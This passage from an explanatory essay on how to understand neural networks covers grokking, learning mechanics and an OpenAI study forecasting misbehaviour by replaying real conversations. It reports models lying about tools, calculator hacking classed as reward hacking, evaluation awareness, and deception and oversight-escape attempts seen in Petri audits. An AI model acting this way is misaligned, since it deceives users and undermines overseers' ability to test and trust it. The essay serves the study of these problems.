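The algorithm is more useful for explaining what happened during training than for checking the finished network, which a computer can test on all 12,769 pairs in moments. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much each earlier version of the network relied on them, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output scores keep only the key frequencies, and excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the scores.

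| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorises the training pairs without using the key frequencies. In the second, it depends increasingly on those frequencies, while its loss on both training and unseen pairs barely changes. The circuit that adds by rotation forms well before the accuracy jumps.

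Weight decay, the part of the training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, probably drives this change. Once the network fits its training data, weight decay favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights, and rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation. The memorised solution therefore fades while the circuit grows. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains the delay. On unseen pairs, the memorised solution produces noise that obscures the circuit's answers, so accuracy jumps only when the circuit becomes strong enough relative to that noise.

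Nanda and colleagues checked consequences of this account. The jump came much later with less weight decay, and it didn't come at all without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a training rule that penalises complicated solutions). When they supplied enough training data, the loss on training pairs and unseen pairs fell sharply together.

Knowing the mechanism here gives information that running the network does not. Someone who tested the network only on unseen pairs would have seen little difference between epoch 2,000 and epoch 9,000, though by epoch 9,000 it had nearly finished building a general solution. But the researchers took the list of key frequencies from the finished network, so they measured progress with hindsight. Their work explains the jump, but they acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when one would come. This is nearly the reverse of De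 Regt and Dieks's oracle, which could predict everything but explain nothing.

The analysis also took much manual effort, and its measures apply only to small networks on one task. Later work has examined why training finds these frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses an even simpler two-layer network and attributes the frequencies to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some candidate frequencies an advantage over others.

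### Learning mechanics

Superposition and grokking are separate puzzles with separate models. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a more general theory is emerging, one that predicts how networks learn. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with branches of physics such as classical and statistical mechanics, and offer five lines of evidence:

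- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, which has several layers but no ReLU or similar function between them, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later.
- Calculations often become simpler for infinitely large networks and remain informative about real ones. The ideal gas law works in a similar way, since its derivation assumes an infinite number of particles but it describes gas in an ordinary container.
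- Simple laws describe some overall measurements. The loss of large networks on new data falls as a power of their size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, though no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step.
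- Networks with different designs often end up alike. Some image generators with different architectures, for example, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The third of these includes a law with a simple partial derivation. Suppose the loss near the bottom of a valley is ½λθ², where θ is a weight's distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent, the basic training rule, changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ, where the learning rate η controls how far the weights move at each step. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In experiments on real networks trained with the full data set at each step, the highest curvature rises close to 2/η and then hovers there. Doubling the learning rate should therefore halve the level at which the curvature settles.

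The derivation explains the value 2/η, but not why the curvature rises towards it, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem for realistic networks. It also doesn't explain why training doesn't diverge at the edge. To explain that, later theorists accounted for how curvature changes as the weights change, and found that overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

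The most practical success on their list concerns the learning rate. Training takes too long if the rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. Developers usually find a good value by trying several, but they can't afford to train a very large network many times. Tuning a small network and copying its learning rate to a large one is cheaper, but under the standard set-up the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider (has more neurons per layer).

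A simplified calculation, not taken from Simon and colleagues, shows why. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. But a training step can shift every weight in the direction that raises the sum. If each weight shifts by η, the sum rises by about ηn. With η = 0.001, the sum rises by 0.1 for a neuron with 100 inputs and by 10 for one with 10,000, so a step size that suits the narrow network would be far too large for the wide one.

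Writing the learning rate as η = η₀/n fixes this. The sum then changes by about η₀ at any width, so a developer can tune η₀ on a narrow network and keep it for a wide one. Simon and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the learning rate is η₀ multiplied by some power of the width, and theorists choose the powers so that training still works as the width goes to infinity. They report that every workable choice either keeps the network's internal features frozen during training or lets them change. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so under this theory the better choice is the second, known as the maximal update parameterization or μP.

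As evidence, Simon and colleagues cite 2022 experiments in which Greg Yang and others trained transformers of various widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard set-up but stayed almost the same under μP. With μP, researchers could therefore predict the best rate for wide networks by testing narrow ones, which take less compute to train.

This answers a question about a network that has not been built yet, so a developer cannot run the network to find the answer. The developer could instead measure the best learning rate at several small widths and extend the trend, which might also predict well. The theory adds a reason to expect the pattern to continue and identifies the quantity to keep fixed.

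Simon and colleagues concede that the infinite-width theory doesn't fully explain why the best training settings transfer from narrow networks to wide ones. The theory describes networks as their width goes to infinity, but developers train networks whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples. Transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows, and researchers have only begun to explain why they do.

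### Complexity and meaning

Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can already record everything about a network, as Gao and Ganguli also noted. A network's architecture, training data, objective and learning rule all interact in ways that depend on the hyperparameters, and no one has yet found a simple description of the training data, even though anyone with access can read them. If this view is right, recording more about a network will help less than finding which quantities follow simple laws.

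Their programme still lacks a general demonstration like the one renormalisation provides for fluids. Many theorists assume that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. The hypothesis would justify ignoring many details of a network's size, but nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if developers could not obtain that benefit any other way.

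The theory's successes also concern overall quantities such as average loss, and Simon and colleagues say that it favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. This is reasonable for a young science, but it limits the theory's use in assurance. The theory might help the pharmacy's developer train the advice network with fewer failed attempts. It can't yet be used to predict whether the network will omit a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, because its equations have no terms for warnings or danger.

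Mechanistic interpretability does deal with meanings like these, but Simon and colleagues describe it as still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. They think this is natural because meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs using the pixels of a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. Modular addition is an exception because the task is itself mathematical, and the researchers could state the mechanism as an equation and test it to within a few per cent. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually make interpretability more rigorous by establishing when its working assumptions hold, including the superposition model's assumption that features correspond to directions.

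## The case for predicting behaviour by simulation at scale

Anyone deciding whether to release a network needs to know what will go wrong and how often. Simulation can estimate both, which a theory of average loss can't yet do.

The hard part of simulation is finding realistic cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took users' past conversations and replayed them with networks that were candidates for release.

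### Replaying real conversations

Developers usually test a new network on prompts written or picked to be difficult. Such tests can show whether a network fails under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use, because the prompts are unusually provocative and cover only the failures someone anticipated. The network may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

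Williams and colleagues call their alternative deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the network now in use. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new network write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies with an automated auditor for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
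4. Add any important new kind to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new network and compare.

The forecast r(X→Y) is the share of bad replies when the new network, X, answers openings taken from the old network Y's conversations. It is meant to predict r(X), the share of bad replies once X is in use. The method relies on the two rates being close, but they could differ because people talk differently to a new network or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. The method also covers only one reply at a time, although simulating several in a row added little in early experiments.

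Much of the method's appeal is that it can turn up failures nobody imagined in advance. OpenAI, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), adds that coverage improves with computing power and not with the manual work of writing tests. The fifth step is just as important, because it lets anyone with the data check whether the forecast was wrong.

### How the forecasts did

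The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and excluded users who had opted out, business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

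The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 behaviours. Some were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and others were misaligned actions, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the behaviours both before and after release, so a lie too subtle for it to detect would be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the two could still match.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used adversarial prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier networks misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts when it releases a network. The other method assumed that every behaviour would be as common as in the previous network.

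Simulation was much better than the adversarial prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the prompts. The sample is small because the prompts cover only disallowed content. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The old and new networks both had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, while the real rate changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18.

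The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

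The comparison with unchanged rates is the harder test, and simulation did not pass it. A few of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why the outcome was mixed:

| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
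| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation performed as a developer would hope. Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. In the last two rows, it predicted a sharp fall, but the rate rose. Calculator hacking, in which the network uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search, occurred 21 times as often as forecast.

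The simulation was closer than the unchanged-rates assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts. If the real rate is θ and the forecast is too low by a factor k, the penalty is approximately θ(ln k − 1 + 1/k). This is proportional to θ, so errors on common behaviours affect the average most. By this formula, the 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts added a larger penalty than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have put it further behind. Twenty behaviours are too few to show which method is more accurate.

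Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where the rates changed most. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This is somewhat reassuring, since developers most need to know about large changes. But nobody can identify that group before release, because that requires knowing how much each rate will change, which is what the forecast is for.

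The team filed its first forecasts in early March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts scored better than the adversarial prompts (p = 0.047 after corrections), but the researchers found and fixed an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the release, did not clearly beat either simpler method.

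### Finding a failure nobody had listed

The third step, the audit, addresses another claim on the pharmacy's list, that no unknown failure exists. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues ran their auditor on a simulation of that release, it identified the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. The behaviour could appear even though the old conversations contained no example of it, because the new network wrote the replies.

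An audit that finds nothing new can also support a numerical claim. After GPT-5.4's release, the auditor found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Suppose the auditor always notices a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would occur 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If no more than ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour are that common, the chance that the auditor missed any of them is at most 5%.

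The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the supposition. The only evidence that the auditor notices new behaviours is one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. Even a perfect auditor would be limited by the sample, because OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because its conversations are unlike those the new network will have, or because its surroundings are unlike the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a third case after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations. Call the original forecast F, the result of this replay R and the real rate A. Then

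F/A = (F/R) × (R/A).

In the first ratio, the network and its simulated surroundings stay the same and only the openings change, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. In the second, the openings come from the right conversations and only the surroundings differ.

The largest errors came mostly from unrealistic surroundings. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a difference they have since removed. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but they have not yet shown this for the 20 behaviours.

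Old conversations could still become the larger problem. In weekly measurements, the rate of the median behaviour varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases. Changes OpenAI made to the service during that time, such as new standing instructions to the network, may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations might help.

### Simulating tools

Realistic test environments are much harder to build for agents, which are networks that act over many steps with tools such as a file system or a browser. A programming agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased network on the real servers would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

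Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a programming agent based on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last turn of each with its successor, GPT-5.5. A judge network then saw a real and a simulated version side by side and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator had four kinds of help:

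- the original session, so that the same command could give the same result;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

This is an impressive improvement, although the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still spot the difference. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4, which produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of this simulation.

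### Whether the network notices the test

Realism also matters because a network can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A network that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test and then misbehave in real use.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, whether they involved programming, mathematics or attempts to provoke misconduct. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The conventional tests often contained simple clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

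They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being under evaluation. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, which check for deception and similar misconduct, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. However, these simulations replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. A newer network has to continue a conversation in which an older one wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the change of style.

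### Simulation without private records

Only a developer has its users' conversations, so a regulator who wanted to repeat the exercise would need a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI networks in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer networks. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two networks would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

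Three-year-old public data are a weak substitute but better than nothing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents the approach as a way for governments and independent researchers to study behaviour under realistic conditions. Outsiders also lack access to the networks' private reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

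Automated auditors work without real conversations. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free auditing tool, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An auditor network then plays the user and invents the documents and tools the scenario needs. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge network scores the transcript. Anthropic tested 14 networks on 111 scenarios and observed deception, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to escape oversight.

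An auditor like this can examine situations that no user has yet created, but it can't predict how often they will arise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are useful for comparing networks but rarely mean much in absolute terms, because they depend on the proportion of scenarios that invite a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

AI models can also tell more easily that they are being tested when the setting is invented. For the second version, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together these changes cut the rate of evaluation awareness in its own Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, some models missed the temptations because they were now buried among routine material.

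Realistic wording alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers gave the auditor a generator whose individual messages were hard to tell from real ones, but the audits as a whole became no more realistic. According to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, a later add-on called Dish runs the network being tested inside the software that would surround it in deployment, with the same instructions and tools. Automated auditing is thus moving towards OpenAI's approach of inventing as little as possible.

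### Wolfram's argument that no short account exists

Some argue that a trained network may have no explanation much shorter than the network itself. If so, a developer who uses simulation for convenience, hoping for a proper explanation later, may never find one.

One such argument rests on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running every step. In one example, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This rule has a shortcut, because a cell will be black after 1,024 steps if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black in the starting row. A slightly different rule, rule 30, also takes account of the cell's own colour. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30, so finding a cell's colour after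 1,024 steps requires calculating the steps.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram argues that trained networks mostly work like the second case. He replaced a network with a grid of cells that each follow one of two simple rules. To train the grid, he changed the rule of one cell at random, kept the change if the result was no worse, and repeated. In one task the grid had to produce a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. In another it had to compute a simple mathematical function, which took 50,000 attempted changes.

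The training worked, but each run arrived at a different arrangement, and few had any recognisable design. For the 50-step task, Wolfram could build an easily understood solution by hand by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but random changes usually did not produce it. He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated behaviour that "happens to work", and that we should not expect a general account of how it works. He adds that anyone who wants to guarantee a system's behaviour in advance must restrict it to reducible computation and so give up much of its power.

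If this is correct, simulation is more than a stopgap, because sampling doesn't need a shortcut. A person can estimate how often rule 30 turns a cell black by running it and counting, even if they can't predict any particular cell. Similarly, a developer can estimate how often a system misbehaves without knowing what causes it, provided the sample resembles real use.

Wolfram's argument for this conclusion is in tension with it, because the argument relies on minimal models. His grids have no weights, language or gradient descent, and he recommends them because they are simple enough to see inside. If we can learn something general about networks from these grids, then a drastically simplified model can explain an important fact about machine learning, but if we can't, his argument has little bearing on real networks. Like anyone who uses a minimal model, he needs evidence that the details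 he left out don't matter.

Wolfram's training method may matter a good deal here. It accepts any change that does no harm, however untidy, and has nothing like the weight decay that plausibly helped Nanda and colleagues' network replace memorised answers with rotation. Their example shows that training can find a compact mechanism, though not that large networks are orderly inside. Wolfram also offers no proof that his trained grids are irreducible, writing only that "we can expect" them to be.

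He acknowledges that any irreducible process contains pockets of regularity, such as the smooth behaviour of a gas whose individual molecules are unpredictable. He sees a similar regularity, of the kind learning mechanics studies, in the smooth training curves of large networks. He doubts whether such regularities will concern anything people care about. That is a fair question, but irreducibility doesn't settle it. A network might be unpredictable word by word while one simple mechanism determines whether it refuses a dangerous request.

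### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make a more concrete case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which very many weak connections together produce behaviour that no single part shows. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences played a part.

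The central argument for simulation is that an explanation short enough to hold in mind probably can't capture what an advanced network does. The network's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation were enough, engineers could probably have built something far smaller in the first place. Any summary will leave out the unusual cases that follow no simple rule, and those are often the dangerous ones.

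Supporters of simulation also point to the poor record of research into models' internal workings. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in a language model appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried other texts. In 2025 Google DeepMind gave lower priority to its leading method for extracting features, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns on more than a decade of such work to be "roughly nonexistent".

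The argument from size is strong against explaining a whole network in a paragraph, but much weaker against explaining one behaviour. A page can't hold an encyclopaedia, but it can explain how the index works well enough for a reader to predict what would happen if someone removed an entry. Much of a large network may likewise be stored detail that a minimal model can leave out. Researchers have to check case by case whether it can leave out the detail around a dangerous behaviour.

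Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour studying the inside of networks, through representation engineering. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level where the most things stay constant. Batterman and Rice give a similar reason for ignoring molecules when explaining how a fluid flows. A pattern that stands for honesty is a drastic simplification of billions of weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore object to explaining networks neuron by neuron, but their objection leaves room for simple models at a higher level.

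### Control without insight

Philosophers discussed what people can learn from simulation long before anyone replayed a chat with an AI system. In *Surprised by a Nanowire*, Lenhard (2005) examines atomic-scale simulations of matter in which both the material and the simulation surprised the researchers. He argues that people can gain practical understanding from a simulation even when they can't follow its workings. By changing the inputs, rerunning it and looking at pictures of the results, they get a feeling for how it behaves. Eventually they can control the phenomenon and state rules for designing things with it.

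People who work with language models every day often know them in this way, which in de Jong and De Haro's terms is the driver's understanding rather than the mechanic's. An engineer may know that a model produces fewer made-up sources when its instructions permit "I don't know" as an answer, and use this successfully for months without knowing why it works.

Lenhard accepts that the simulation itself stays opaque. On the philosopher Paul Humphreys's standard account, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. A computer takes too many steps for anyone to follow, so a scientist can write every line of a simulation and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* notes that the causes of opacity can differ with the context and the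 person, and so should the remedies. For example, an outside auditor can't inspect OpenAI's conversations because they are private, and access would fix that. But OpenAI's own staff have full access to the weights and still face more arithmetic than they could follow.

The study of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 shows how much this kind of control can achieve. Williams and colleagues changed one thing at a time, traced most of the forecasting error to the simulated surroundings, and then fixed what they took to be the fault. They learned about their own simulation in the way Lenhard describes.

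The researchers did not learn why the network opens a browser to do a sum and presents it as a search. Williams and colleagues classify the behaviour as reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Perhaps training rewarded the use of the browser whether or not the search was useful. Replaying conversations can't test that idea, because every replay uses the weights produced by that training. More replays could help researchers learn when the behaviour occurs, for instance by taking the browser away or adding a proper calculator. To learn why it occurs, they would have to retrain the network with a different reward or trace what happens inside it just before it opens the browser. The study includes neither experiment.

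## Views on which neither simplicity nor scale decides

Replaying conversations did not explain why GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator, and a simple model of the behaviour might not have explained it either. Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that people need evidence connecting a model to its target in order to understand the target with it, and that the model's complexity does not determine how much they can understand. Isaac Held, a climate scientist, argues that understanding a complex system takes a series of models, from very simple to very detailed, each adding one source of complexity to the last.

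### Schelling's board and a hospital's network

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) compares Schelling's model of segregation with Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 patients. They tested its predictions of new diagnoses in 2014 for 76,214 patients, across 78 medical problems. It was more accurate than competing methods and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who helped build it, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

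Sullivan disagrees with a common view among philosophers that Schelling's model should give more understanding because anyone can follow it. She points out that people could follow it from the beginning, when it did not yet explain segregation in any real city. Social scientists tested it only many years later and found limited evidence that residents' preferences are one actual cause of segregation. The tests left the model as simple as before but reduced its link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is meant to explain.

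Sullivan also argues that a model can be partly opaque and still help people understand something. A climate scientist whose program needs the number 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 doesn't have to know the order in which the computer multiplies. Schelling's model gives the same result whether it is run with coins on a board or in any programming language, and the universality explanations that Batterman and Rice describe also leave out low-level detail.

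She accepts that if people knew only that a mixed board goes in and a segregated one comes out, they would learn almost nothing about cities. But Deep Patient's makers know more than that about their network, because they chose its architecture and training method. Saliency maps can also help researchers catch gross errors, such as an image classifier's reliance on snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs.

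According to Sullivan, Deep Patient shows that medical records alone can be enough to predict schizophrenia. It does not explain why a particular patient falls ill, because nobody has established that the patterns it relies on reflect what makes a difference to the disease. She thinks a network that detects melanoma in photographs is better placed to offer explanations, since doctors already have evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer.

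### Predicting well for the wrong reasons

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that a model needs a link to its target, but they think Sullivan underestimates the harm that opacity does. A factorial has a one-line definition, so it doesn't matter how the computer calculates it, but nobody has a comparable description of the function that a trained network computes. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784, or about 10^236, forms, and people have labelled only tens of thousands of them. Schelling also chose his model's rules and could reason about their effects, whereas a network acquires its rules in training.

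Their main worry is that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. They cite a hospital case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the records only because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. Sending them home as low-risk would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because this program produced readable rules. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but nobody could read it to check whether it relied on the same pattern.

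Sullivan could call this link uncertainty, since the rule did not reflect the effect of asthma. Räz and Beisbart anticipate that answer. They argue that finding out which features a network relies on is part of understanding the network, so nobody can reduce link uncertainty without also reducing ignorance of the network. The pneumonia case supports them, because the evidence of a faulty link came from reading the rule. *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning* (Jebeile, Lam and Räz 2020) makes a similar point about climate science. If a small change in the input greatly changes a network's output, researchers need to know whether the climate is that sensitive or only the network is.

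Räz and Beisbart don't dispute Sullivan's point that making a model simple or transparent doesn't connect it to the phenomenon it models. They also allow that opaque networks can reveal correlations and suggest hypotheses. But they hold, against Sullivan, that if understanding requires something close to a correct explanation, ignorance of how a network works limits what people can understand with it. Jensen (2026) responds to Sullivan in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* by treating networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing what produces them.

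### When the network is the thing studied

In Sullivan's examples, researchers use a network as a model to learn about disease, whereas a safety researcher wants to understand the network itself. Sullivan accepts that not knowing how a model works inside can prevent people from understanding that model, so a developer can't cite her argument as a reason not to look inside a network.

Link uncertainty carries over, but the link now runs from the researcher's representation to the deployed network. Suppose the pharmacy's developer trains a small network to flag dangerous drug combinations and finds a circuit in it that fails when a customer uses a brand name. The circuit may be easy to understand, but the developer learns nothing about the advice network from it until someone finds a similar circuit there. The developer must then disable that circuit and see whether the omissions change. Even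 if they do, the circuit might account for only a few of the warnings that real customers don't receive.

Because a simulated deployment runs the actual weights, researchers need less evidence that it represents the inside of the network accurately. They still need evidence that its questions and environment resemble real use, and OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking went wrong mainly because of the environment. A more detailed representation can therefore be a weaker guide to actual use than a cruder one, if it is detailed about the wrong things.

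Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that the risk of harmful error raises the standard for validating a model against the world. A few hundred realistic tests might be enough for a spelling corrector, but not for a network that recommends drug doses.

### Simple models of another model

Some simple models have a network as their target from the start. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses small decision trees and lists of rules that researchers train to copy a network's answers. If the network computes f(x), researchers want a much simpler M with M(x) ≈ f(x) for as many inputs as possible. A tree that copies a network for predicting diabetes might check blood sugar, then weight, then age. Because its target is the network rather than diabetes, the tree should reproduce the network's mistakes too.

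Anyone with access to the network can easily gather evidence for this link by running the network and the tree on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. But the count can mislead. If dangerous cases make up 1% of inputs, a tree could agree with the network 99% of the time and be wrong about every dangerous case.

Páez says that such models show how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, but contain no information about the algorithm that connects them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which concerns outputs alone, from explanatory faithfulness, which they judge by comparing an explanation's steps with the network's activations layer by layer. A decision tree trained only on the network's outputs has no such steps to compare, so it can be faithful only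 in the behavioural sense.

A surrogate model may be enough for some users. Páez argues that its value depends on who uses it and for what, and that a doctor can learn from one roughly what a network can do and how far to trust it. But the method works only when the inputs mean something to people, as age and blood sugar do. Decision trees are also unstable, because a small change in the training data can alter a question near the top and everything below it. Two trees might therefore copy the network almost equally well but lead a doctor to understand it quite differently.

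All these simplified explanations are false in places, and some critics reject them for that reason. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* defends explaining an opaque system through a second, simpler model. Sullivan has since proposed asking whether an explanation's distortions work as legitimate idealisations, like those of the natural sciences, or make the explanation deceptive. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires examining the network. A tree can reasonably leave out the time of day if it hardly affects the pharmacy network's advice. But if the tree wrongly shows the network checking the customer's age, a pharmacist might stop checking it themselves.

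### Held's case for a hierarchy

It is hard to establish a link between two systems that differ in many ways at once. A toy network with five features differs from a deployed language model in size, data, training and purpose. If a result from the toy network doesn't hold in the language model, nobody can tell which difference caused the failure. Climate scientists face a similar gap between a few equations for a fluid on a rotating sphere and a full simulation of the Earth.

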